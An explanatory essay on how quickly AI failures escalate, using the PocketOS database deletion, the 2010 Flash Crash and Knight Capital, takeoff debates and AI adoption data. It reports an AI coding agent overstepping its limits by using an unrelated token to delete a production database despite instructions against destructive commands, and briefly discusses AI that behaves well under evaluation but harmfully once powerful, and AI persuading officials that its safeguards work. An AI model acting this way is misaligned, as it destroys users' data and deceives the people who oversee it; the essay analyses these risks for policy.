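# How fast failures of advanced AI would escalate

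## What escalation speed means and why it matters

Escalation speed is how quickly a failure or misuse of an artificial intelligence (AI) system turns into severe harm. It matters because most ways of handling dangerous technology, from product recalls to new laws, depend on someone having time to notice a problem and act on it. Some researchers expect the harms of advanced AI to build up over years, at the pace of earlier technologies such as electricity. Others expect that a capable enough system could do irreversible damage within weeks or hours. Each side could be right about different failures, and the disagreement is partly due to people using "speed" to mean several things.

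### One failure and its timeline

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running programs or using websites. This one was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned only a staging environment, a test copy of the software. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data, describes what happened in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the Railway account, and used it to send a delete command. Railway's programming interface ran such commands immediately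 and offered no way to undo them.

The failure started with that command, and nine seconds later the database and its attached backups were gone, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. The failure was detected quickly, and Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The response took far longer. After more than 30 hours, Crane still did not know whether anyone could recover the data, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage.

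The fourth moment is the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent the bad outcome, even if the harm is not yet visible. PocketOS never passed it, but for more than a day Crane had good reason to think it had done so at second nine, because Railway had at first indicated that it could not recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster, and PocketOS got all its data back.

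Three intervals connect these moments.

| Interval | Runs from | Runs until | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation time | the start of the failure | the harm is severe or can no longer be undone | 9 seconds |
| Detection time | the start of the failure | someone able to act knows of it | under 10 minutes |
| Response time | detection | the harm stops growing | more than 30 hours |

The harm in this case was severe but reversible, which saved the company. Afterwards, Railway gave its programming interface the 48-hour delay that its dashboard already had. An agent can still send the same command just as fast, but the loss now becomes final only two days later. Railway lengthened the time this kind of failure takes to escalate without changing the AI.

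### The timing condition

People can adapt to a failure while it unfolds only if

detection time + response time < escalation time.

Suppose deleted data stays recoverable for 48 hours. A firm that notices the loss after 20 hours and needs 10 more to restore everything finishes with 18 hours to spare. Now suppose the deletion happens at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 8 a.m. on Monday. Detection then takes 62 hours, so the data can no longer be recovered by the time anyone could respond.

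Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, since a timely response can still be the wrong one. The condition also applies to each failure separately. Railway fixed its interface too late to prevent the outage at PocketOS but in time for its other customers. A society can likewise learn from a long run of failures that each escalate faster than it can respond, provided it survives each one. The condition is strictest when society would not survive the first failure.

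This comparison is easily confused with another, between how often AI systems change and how long people need to adjust their safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) writes that one as an inequality too: the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems is shorter than the time needed to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. The paper then points out that this alone does not make safeguards inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and a developer can postpone deployment until further safeguards are ready. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot alter it directly, and neither can a more capable successor with the same access, though harm could still occur by other routes, for instance if the agent's output feeds a system with wider permissions. People can also have inadequate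 control over a system without any acceleration, as in the PocketOS case. Railway's interface had always run any command that came with a valid token, and the danger arose when a new kind of user began working with that old arrangement.

### Three speeds that people confuse

When people argue about whether AI is "moving fast", they may mean how quickly AI capabilities grow, how quickly AI spreads through society, or how quickly one failure does damage once it has begun. Any of these can be fast while the others are slow. The spread through society is usually called diffusion, which includes the changes in work and organisation that using a technology requires.

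At PocketOS, one agent with one badly scoped token did damage fast, without a sudden leap in capability or wide adoption. Social media recommendation algorithms, by contrast, spread fast across platforms. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how competition from TikTok pushed rival platforms to rely more on them. But any damage came slowly enough that nobody can measure it cleanly, and researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms do.

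Capability may also run far ahead of diffusion, judging by experts' forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, it was 2116. Different wordings of the same question can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years, far too little to explain the 69-year gap. Sarma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about AI arises because some people are forecasting technical capability and others deployment or the transformation of society. Much disagreement remains even when everyone uses the same definitions.

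### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

*Takeoff speeds*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), proposes a test that outsiders could check, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, while at 3 percent a year doubling takes about 23 years. So Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be the fastest economic change in history, and much of what he calls slow would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Two people who agree that takeoff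 will be slow can have in mind timescales that differ by a century.

Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and robots. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields by 2028. On the classic fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs automated factories and laboratories, so the same change takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all. Cotra thinks most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk comes from different estimates of this number.

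Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, objects to measuring escalation speed by economic growth. He argues that people should care about the point of no return, which may come before any change appears in the growth figures. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and a loss of control, but the two require different capabilities and follow them after different delays, so there is no particular reason to expect them together. Kokotajlo suspects that faster growth is often the later of the two. To speed up the world economy, AI has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, build factories and take markets from incumbents. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be useless for that, but it might be enough to steer a political faction. It would not need to conquer anything at first, because it could be enough to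 persuade officials that its safeguards work and that the people asking for more safeguards are paranoid.

As a historical parallel, Kokotajlo notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output only began its steep climb around 1850. The parallel is weaker than it looks because the leading countries were already changing visibly before 1700. One reader cited population estimates that put Britain's growth at 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, up from 0.14 percent over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the most advanced countries is a better gauge than world output, and thought the share prices of AI companies were better still.

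Growth figures can mislead even if AI improves gradually. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives the example of an economy in which AI is a small part until just before it becomes the largest, so output jumps late and suddenly. A government that waits for a warning in the economic statistics could therefore wait too long. None of this proves that the point of no return comes early, and Kokotajlo allows that it could come years after growth picks up.

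### The two camps

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. They expect its large effects to take decades, mainly because organisations are slow to change how they work. They think the risks come from deploying AI, so even an arbitrarily large speed-up in AI research would not by itself bring sudden harm. They also expect that a system that takes commands too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone gave it power over major ones. PocketOS does not fit that expectation well, because nobody had decided to give the agent power over the production database. The agent got it from a token that happened to be on the disk. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They accept that very rapid adoption could leave regulators too late, though in 2025 they had seen no example of such rapid adoption in consequential work.

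The other camp is named after *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI changes the world more than the Industrial Revolution did. This camp expects continuous progress that accelerates sharply once AI systems automate AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement. TheScenario's title gives the year its writers thought most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later. Their forecasts have since moved earlier in response to events. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), members of the same group all expect that in 2027 a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up its AI ones, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, put the chance of it happening before 2029 at only 50 percent.

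In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in 2025, the two camps agree that AI will behave broadly like a normal technology until there is "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that things would not be normal at all if someone built and deployed such systems within a decade. They disagree about what holds progress back. The *AI 2027* group thinks it is the research ability of the AI systems themselves, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it is the slow feedback that comes from using systems in the real world. Resolving this disagreement about capabilities and diffusion would not establish how fast a given failure does its damage.

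### Kinds of failure, and what to do about them

In an accident, a system malfunctions without anyone intending harm. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, and the AI may work perfectly. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its developer or user did not intend, even though it runs as designed or as commanded. Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. The PocketOS agent took a step nobody had asked for, which is misalignment on a small scale. But that step would have done no harm without the overbroad token and the missing undo, and most people would call the incident an accident.

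The kind of failure especially affects how long detection takes. Accidents tend to be obvious, as when car-rental firms suddenly cannot look up their bookings. People who misuse AI try to hide it, and Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to show how easy that can be: a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for fraud. Misalignment could be even harder to detect if a system behaves well under evaluation and harmfully only once it has gained enough power. The point of no return might then pass before anyone noticed that a failure had begun. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They regard deception during evaluation as an engineering problem in which defenders have an advantage because they can examine the system's internals.

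Escalation speed affects the choice between two policies, resilience and nonproliferation. Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm, adapt and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build it through early warning systems, stronger defences and wide access to AI for defenders. Nonproliferation limits who can get powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on models that anyone may download. Resilience depends heavily on detecting and responding to a failure within the escalation time. If that is impossible and nothing can slow the damage, the failure has to be prevented from starting, and the case for restricting access becomes much stronger.

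Restriction also has weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that relying on a few guarded models leaves the world vulnerable if one leaks or has a flaw that every application inherits. They concede that the open releases they favour could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Both overestimating and underestimating the pace would therefore do harm, and they doubt that a compromise between restriction and openness would work.

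Some measures avoid the dilemma. Neither Railway's 48-hour delay nor a token that opens only the test environment restricts anyone's access to AI. In the Asterisk essay, both camps support independent audits and public reporting of safety incidents, which could speed up detection. Both also oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons.

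## How slowly organisations adopt AI, and which harms that slows

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly because many people have to act before a new method affects anyone. They describe four steps. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies develop it into products (innovation). People and firms decide to use the products (adoption), and that use spreads through society (diffusion). If harm comes mainly from AI in use, as they believe, whatever slows these steps should also slow the harm, though this holds much better for some failures than for others.

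### What slows each step

Invention matters least to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they expect the later steps to stay slow however fast invention becomes, even if AI systems end up improving themselves. They do think invention has limits, such as the cost of computing and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and an analysis of over a billion citations in 241 subjects found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

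Product development is slow where mistakes can do serious damage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. This took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving. Much of what an organisation knows is also never written down, and privacy rules can keep one firm's lessons from reaching another.

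The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The paper attributes the two decades to how inefficiently past AI learned from data, and argues that nobody has shown that future AI must be equally inefficient. This seems right about learning to drive, but it is less convincing about showing that a car is safe, because measuring how often a car causes rare, fatal crashes requires a great many miles of driving, however quickly the car learned.

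Adoption takes time even when a product is free and available to everyone at once, because people have to change how they work and learn what the product gets wrong. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse deployment with diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Measured by share of adults, generative AI still spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20 percent within three years, though computers were expensive and chatbots are free to try.

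Diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, is the slowest step. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Some institutions never make such changes. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

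Safety concerns slow adoption further when decisions have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as who will commit another crime, or which child is at risk of maltreatment. Most used simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and none used a transformer, the design behind today's language models. One reason for this caution is that complex models fail in ways testers don't foresee. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

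The sepsis tool's failure is a reason for hospitals to be careful, but it is awkward evidence for slow adoption because they were already using the tool when it failed.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Adoption has grown considerably since that 2024 survey, though estimates of the growth depend on whom researchers ask and what they count. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In November 2025 it widened the question from "producing goods or services" to any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, uses the wider question. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the answers to October 2026, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, breaks them down by firm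 size.

Other researchers get higher numbers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for an AI product among customers of the payments company Ramp, who are not a random sample. Researchers have also surveyed workers directly. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, survey about 5,000 US adults each quarter, and Gallup polled 23,717 employees, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

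| Group | Date | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US businesses | early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses with 250 or more staff | October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| US businesses that pay for AI | September 2026 | more than half | FRED Blog |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
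| US workers who use generative AI for their job | May 2026 | 45% | Bick and colleagues |
| US employees who use any AI at work | February 2026 | half | Tom's Hardware |

Most of this use is still light. Only 28 percent of the employees in the Gallup poll used AI daily or a few times a week. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but executives averaged 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In the Census paper, 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. In Britain, the share of businesses using AI has risen from 12 to 35 percent since 2023, but the average adopter uses only 1.6 AI tools, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption*.

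The most useful measure of the pace of adoption is the share of all work hours in which people use generative AI. It rose from 4.1 percent in the second half of 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Over the same period, the time workers estimated they saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of work hours. The range for August 2024 is not comparable, because the researchers later changed how they asked about time. At that rate the share doubles roughly every two and a half years and would reach half of all work hours in another seven or eight. That is much faster than electrification, but it would still take years rather than weeks. The trend is short, though, and could easily speed up or slow down.

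Bick and colleagues found that weekly hours per user at work have stayed flat, so most of the growth comes from new users. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because four out of five occupations have adoption rates above 20 percent, but no task exceeds 70 percent. This may change, because workers who use AI for one task tend to try it on others. If learning the tool takes a one-off effort, as they suggest, use should deepen as workers gain experience.

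### Why slow adoption might keep failures small

Slow adoption limits how many people and decisions a flaw can affect, and it gives people time to notice the flaw while little is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned.

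Gradual adoption can give a firm time to correct dangerous flaws that testing missed. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 tasks, at random. A firm that tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such mistake. If the firm then gives it 1,000 tasks a day, the first mistake should come after about ten days, which leaves time to correct the system before many more happen. If customers instead give it a million tasks a day from the start, the first mistake should come after about a quarter of an hour, and about a hundred should happen on the first day.

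Testing an AI system on minor tasks first works only if someone recognises its early mistakes and they resemble the ones it would make when more is at stake. A system that behaved well only while it had little power would pass every trial. The system also has to stay the same after people come to trust it. The AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In 2025 its developer released an update, which the group describes as untested, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people went back to asking it for facts without first testing the new version on minor questions.

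In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Their economic argument is that better AI won't remove the obstacles to its diffusion. On safety, they mainly argue that people can control AI without first giving it the right values, using tools such as limits on what a system can access, monitoring, and mechanisms that stop it automatically when it crosses a threshold. Evidence that firms adopt AI slowly therefore doesn't show that the firms that have adopted it are using these tools.

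### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive users determine how quickly AI spreads and institutions find out later. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of 50 prediction tools comes from a time when a hospital had to buy a specialised model, hold long meetings about it, hire experts to install it and train its staff. Now a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The group cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

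Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey of doctors, by the American Medical Association. A majority used AI, but that included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The gap between 76 and 12 percent is so large that the two surveys must have counted different things. Neither number measures how often doctors acted on a wrong answer.

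The 2026 data support the claim that staff use AI without waiting for their institutions to adopt it. In the Census paper, 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, but workers used it for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, sometimes without any formal decision by the firm. Unapproved use may be more common than these figures suggest. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* mentions a news report that nearly half of US employees use AI tools their employer has banned, though this secondhand figure deserves little weight.

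Adoption of generative AI is not slow in every occupation where a mistake could be serious. Among licensed practical nurses it is low, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Ten percent use it at work, and Bick and colleagues found no recorded use in tasks such as collecting specimens from patients or maintaining medical equipment. But the rate is 85 percent among information security analysts and 82 percent among network and computer systems administrators, the highest after computer and information research scientists, at 87 percent. These analysts and administrators often hold the passwords to everyone else's systems. The survey does not measure how much authority AI has in these jobs, because it counts a network administrator who asks a chatbot to explain an error message the same as one who lets an agent run commands with full access.

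Whether the boldest adopters set the pace depends on the kind of harm. Mass unemployment would require most firms to adopt AI, so average adoption is the right measure for it. A single disastrous failure needs only one adopter, so it could happen even when average adoption is low. But bold adopters can also make others safer, because they fail first and others can learn from their failures, as Railway did from the PocketOS deletion. A reckless adopter endangers society as a whole mainly when its first failure is too big to recover from, or when nobody outside hears about its smaller failures. Narayanan and Kapoor concede one possible failure of that size, in which an agent that controls almost every consumer device causes catastrophic data loss. They treat it as a reason to prevent any company from becoming that dominant.

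### Adopters the surveys miss

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the only adopters that matter much are the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces. The laboratories face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, and can use their newest models immediately. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, a step the scenario had placed in late 2026.

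The business surveys can hardly test this claim. The Census Bureau's survey draws on 1.2 million businesses, of which a leading AI laboratory would be only one, and does not cover the armed forces. Even if every laboratory used AI for everything, the national average would hardly change. Hours of use may also be a poor guide to influence. The group points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. Several news outlets suspected that this had happened with the US tariffs of April 2025, because popular chatbots recommended a similar formula, but the government denied it.

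Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need a deeper study. That is a fair limit, but it means their conclusion about slow adoption does not extend to the armed forces, which are one of the three groups their opponents worry about most and the users most likely to give AI control over weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can and must regulate new high-stakes uses of AI as they appear, the way regulators introduced circuit breakers for stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010. Their other large concession is that rules could come too late if adoption were very fast, and in 2025 they named the adoption rate as something to keep watching. Since then, the share of health care and social assistance businesses that use AI has risen from 18.1 to 27.6 percent in eleven months, according to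 Kent Applied, a faster rise than among businesses generally. But a clinic that uses AI to write its invoices counts the same as one that uses it to choose treatments, so this figure doesn't show whether AI is spreading fast in consequential work, which is what would worry Narayanan and Kapoor.

Ordinary businesses seem to predict their own adoption of AI well, which gives regulators who read the surveys about half a year's notice. According to the Federal Reserve, around 9 percent of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June matched. There is no comparable public forecast of what an AI laboratory will do with its own models.

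### Misuse does not wait for adoption

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts that AI is changing the economy slowly. He notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, US economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and even radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable, were seeing their employment and wages rise. But he does not accept that AI's risks are those of a normal technology. His objection, as Kapoor and Narayanan describe it, is that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not know about, including in hacking and biology. That might justify extraordinary measures, such as forbidding companies to sell certain models.

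Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and conceded that attackers can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Once a capable model is available, the procurement, training and legal review that slow down a hospital or a bank barely affect someone who wants to attack one. For misuse, therefore, their case depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same capability.

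Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about the balance between attackers and defenders because of how earlier hacking tools turned out. For years, automated tools such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with unusual inputs until something breaks, have found security flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited more because they had deeper access to their own systems and could fix the flaws they found. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the internet's early years, malicious software that spread by itself gave attackers a clear advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

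Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions would buy much time. Models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones, and AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that makes nuclear weapons easier to control. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for longer, governments would have to control which models companies may release and perhaps what researchers may publish. This would burden people who have done nothing wrong, to prevent harms that may never occur. They see some value in milder measures, such as testing models before release, if these give defenders a few months to prepare.

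A few months may not be enough, because defenders do have to go through the slow steps of adoption. The essay lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. Each has to find money for better protection, choose a product and teach its staff to use it. In Willison's figures, the share of large firms using AI for anything at all took about eight months of 2026 to rise from around 30 to 40.7 percent, and among firms with fewer than 50 staff it was still only 21 to 24 percent in October. Slow adoption therefore protects society from badly tested AI but leaves it more exposed to people who use AI as a weapon. The exception is protection that doesn't require each victim to act. The maker of a browser or an operating system can fix a flaw for millions of people through an automatic update, and an email provider can filter phishing before anyone reads it.

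Thompson's objection is therefore stronger than the history of fuzzers suggests, at least for organisations that must defend themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan propose investing in those organisations, for example by paying experts to find flaws in hospital and power-grid software before attackers do. They admit that this requires governments to pass laws, allocate money and coordinate many agencies, which the US federal government does badly. When they wrote, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which both camps support. They expect governments that keep neglecting such work to be forced eventually into restrictions that cost more and protect less.

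## Automated systems that act faster than people can react

Slow adoption keeps automated systems out of many organisations, but it does not slow down a system that is already running. A simple product gives a rough estimate of the harm a faulty system does before someone stops it:

harm = copies running × actions per second × average harm per action × seconds until it stops

If a clerk enters one wrong order a minute and a supervisor notices after ten minutes, the firm has ten wrong orders to deal with. A program that makes the same mistake 1,000 times a second would enter 600,000 wrong orders in that time, and a hundred copies would enter 60 million. Programs that can copy themselves could push the number higher without anyone starting the new copies.

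Permissions limit the total damage, because a program cannot sell or delete what it has no access to. Actions that people can reverse also do less damage.

The product doesn't count the actions of other automated systems that react to the fault. If each faulty action triggers an average of 0.5 actions elsewhere, each of those triggers another 0.5, and so on, the total reaches twice the original number. At an average of 0.9, it reaches ten times the original. At one or more, the total keeps growing until something stops the chain or there is nothing left to act on. Reactions of this kind drove the first of two well-documented failures in US share trading, while the second came from a single firm's software.

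### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 1,000 points within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the regulator for futures trading, which traced the crash to a mutual fund that apparently wanted protection against falling share prices. The fund used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of E-Mini futures (75,000 contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index). The algorithm aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It took about 20 minutes, whereas the same fund had taken five hours to make a sale of at least that size, partly by hand, within the previous year.

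Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within moments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's algorithm starts selling. Investors are already nervous, and buy orders for the contract have shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated. The futures price falls about 3 percent. Volume is rising, so the fund's algorithm sells faster. |
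| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts and end up with only about 200 more than before. The price falls another 1.7 percent, and buy orders dwindle to $58 million. |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange pauses trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadies and begins to recover. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | A second crisis hits individual shares. Some trade for a penny and others for $100,000. |
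| 2:51 | The fund's algorithm stops selling, six minutes into the recovery. |

The algorithm used trading volume as a sign that there were enough buyers. But much of that volume came from programs trading the same contracts back and forth. The algorithm sold about one contract for every eleven traded in the previous minute, even if nobody wanted to keep them.

No person could have understood and stopped the fall in futures in the 15 seconds before the pause. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, told the authorities that futures and shares had moved almost in step until then. After the pause, futures stopped falling, while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling steeply. This comparison is close to a natural experiment on the effect of the pause, although CME was describing its own product and some buyers might have returned anyway.

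Other automatic stops made things worse. Many trading firms had systems that shut down when prices moved too far, and their staff then had to work out whether the prices were real. Some firms stopped bidding, which left even fewer buyers. The exchange's pause worked better because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment.

The crisis was mostly over by 3 p.m. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, all at prices over 60 percent away from their 2:40 level, so anyone who had sold at half the 2:40 price bore the loss. Still, of the 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98 percent traded within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, and fewer than 40 million traded outside that range.

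The stock market had circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading after a large enough fall, but none triggered that day. On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, regulators introduced breakers for individual shares. If the price of a share in one of the 500 largest companies moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in that share stopped for five minutes. Regulators were also considering a system of price limits for individual shares. That system is now in force, and the LULD Operating Committee's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* covers its operation.

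### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of unintended trades. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how this happened.

In the days before the failure, a technician had copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, and nobody had checked the work. The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that turned that function on. The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the function would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was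 complete.

At 8:01 a.m. an internal system began emailing staff an error message that named the old function. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, but they were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

Before the opening, Knight had also received 212 small customer orders for the opening auction. The old function processed them, and once the market opened it kept sending orders that customers had never placed. Senior staff saw almost immediately that an account was filling up with unexpected trades. Their monitoring screen gave no alarms, did not display the limits, and lagged when volume was high. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. The account also collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these came from.

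Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started running the old function too.

By the time Knight stopped sending orders, at about 10:15, it had made 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. Knight had to bear the final loss, about $10 million for each minute of trading. Within a year, its parent company had merged with another trading firm.

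Knight's senior staff saw the positions growing from the start that morning, so detection was not the main problem. The firm lacked a rule for when to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident and that its order system could not halt itself.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and checklist but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. By then the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic controls against such orders, and Knight's own review had concluded that it complied.

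### AI agents that delete data

The trading programs followed fixed instructions, even when the results were bad. An AI agent can also choose a harmful step that nobody wrote into it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 had hit a login problem in the test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Crane writes that the token it used was for managing web domains and was in a file unrelated to the task. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

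PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. The car-rental businesses that use it had renters arriving that Saturday to collect vehicles, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS got the lost data back on 27 April, three days after the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware.

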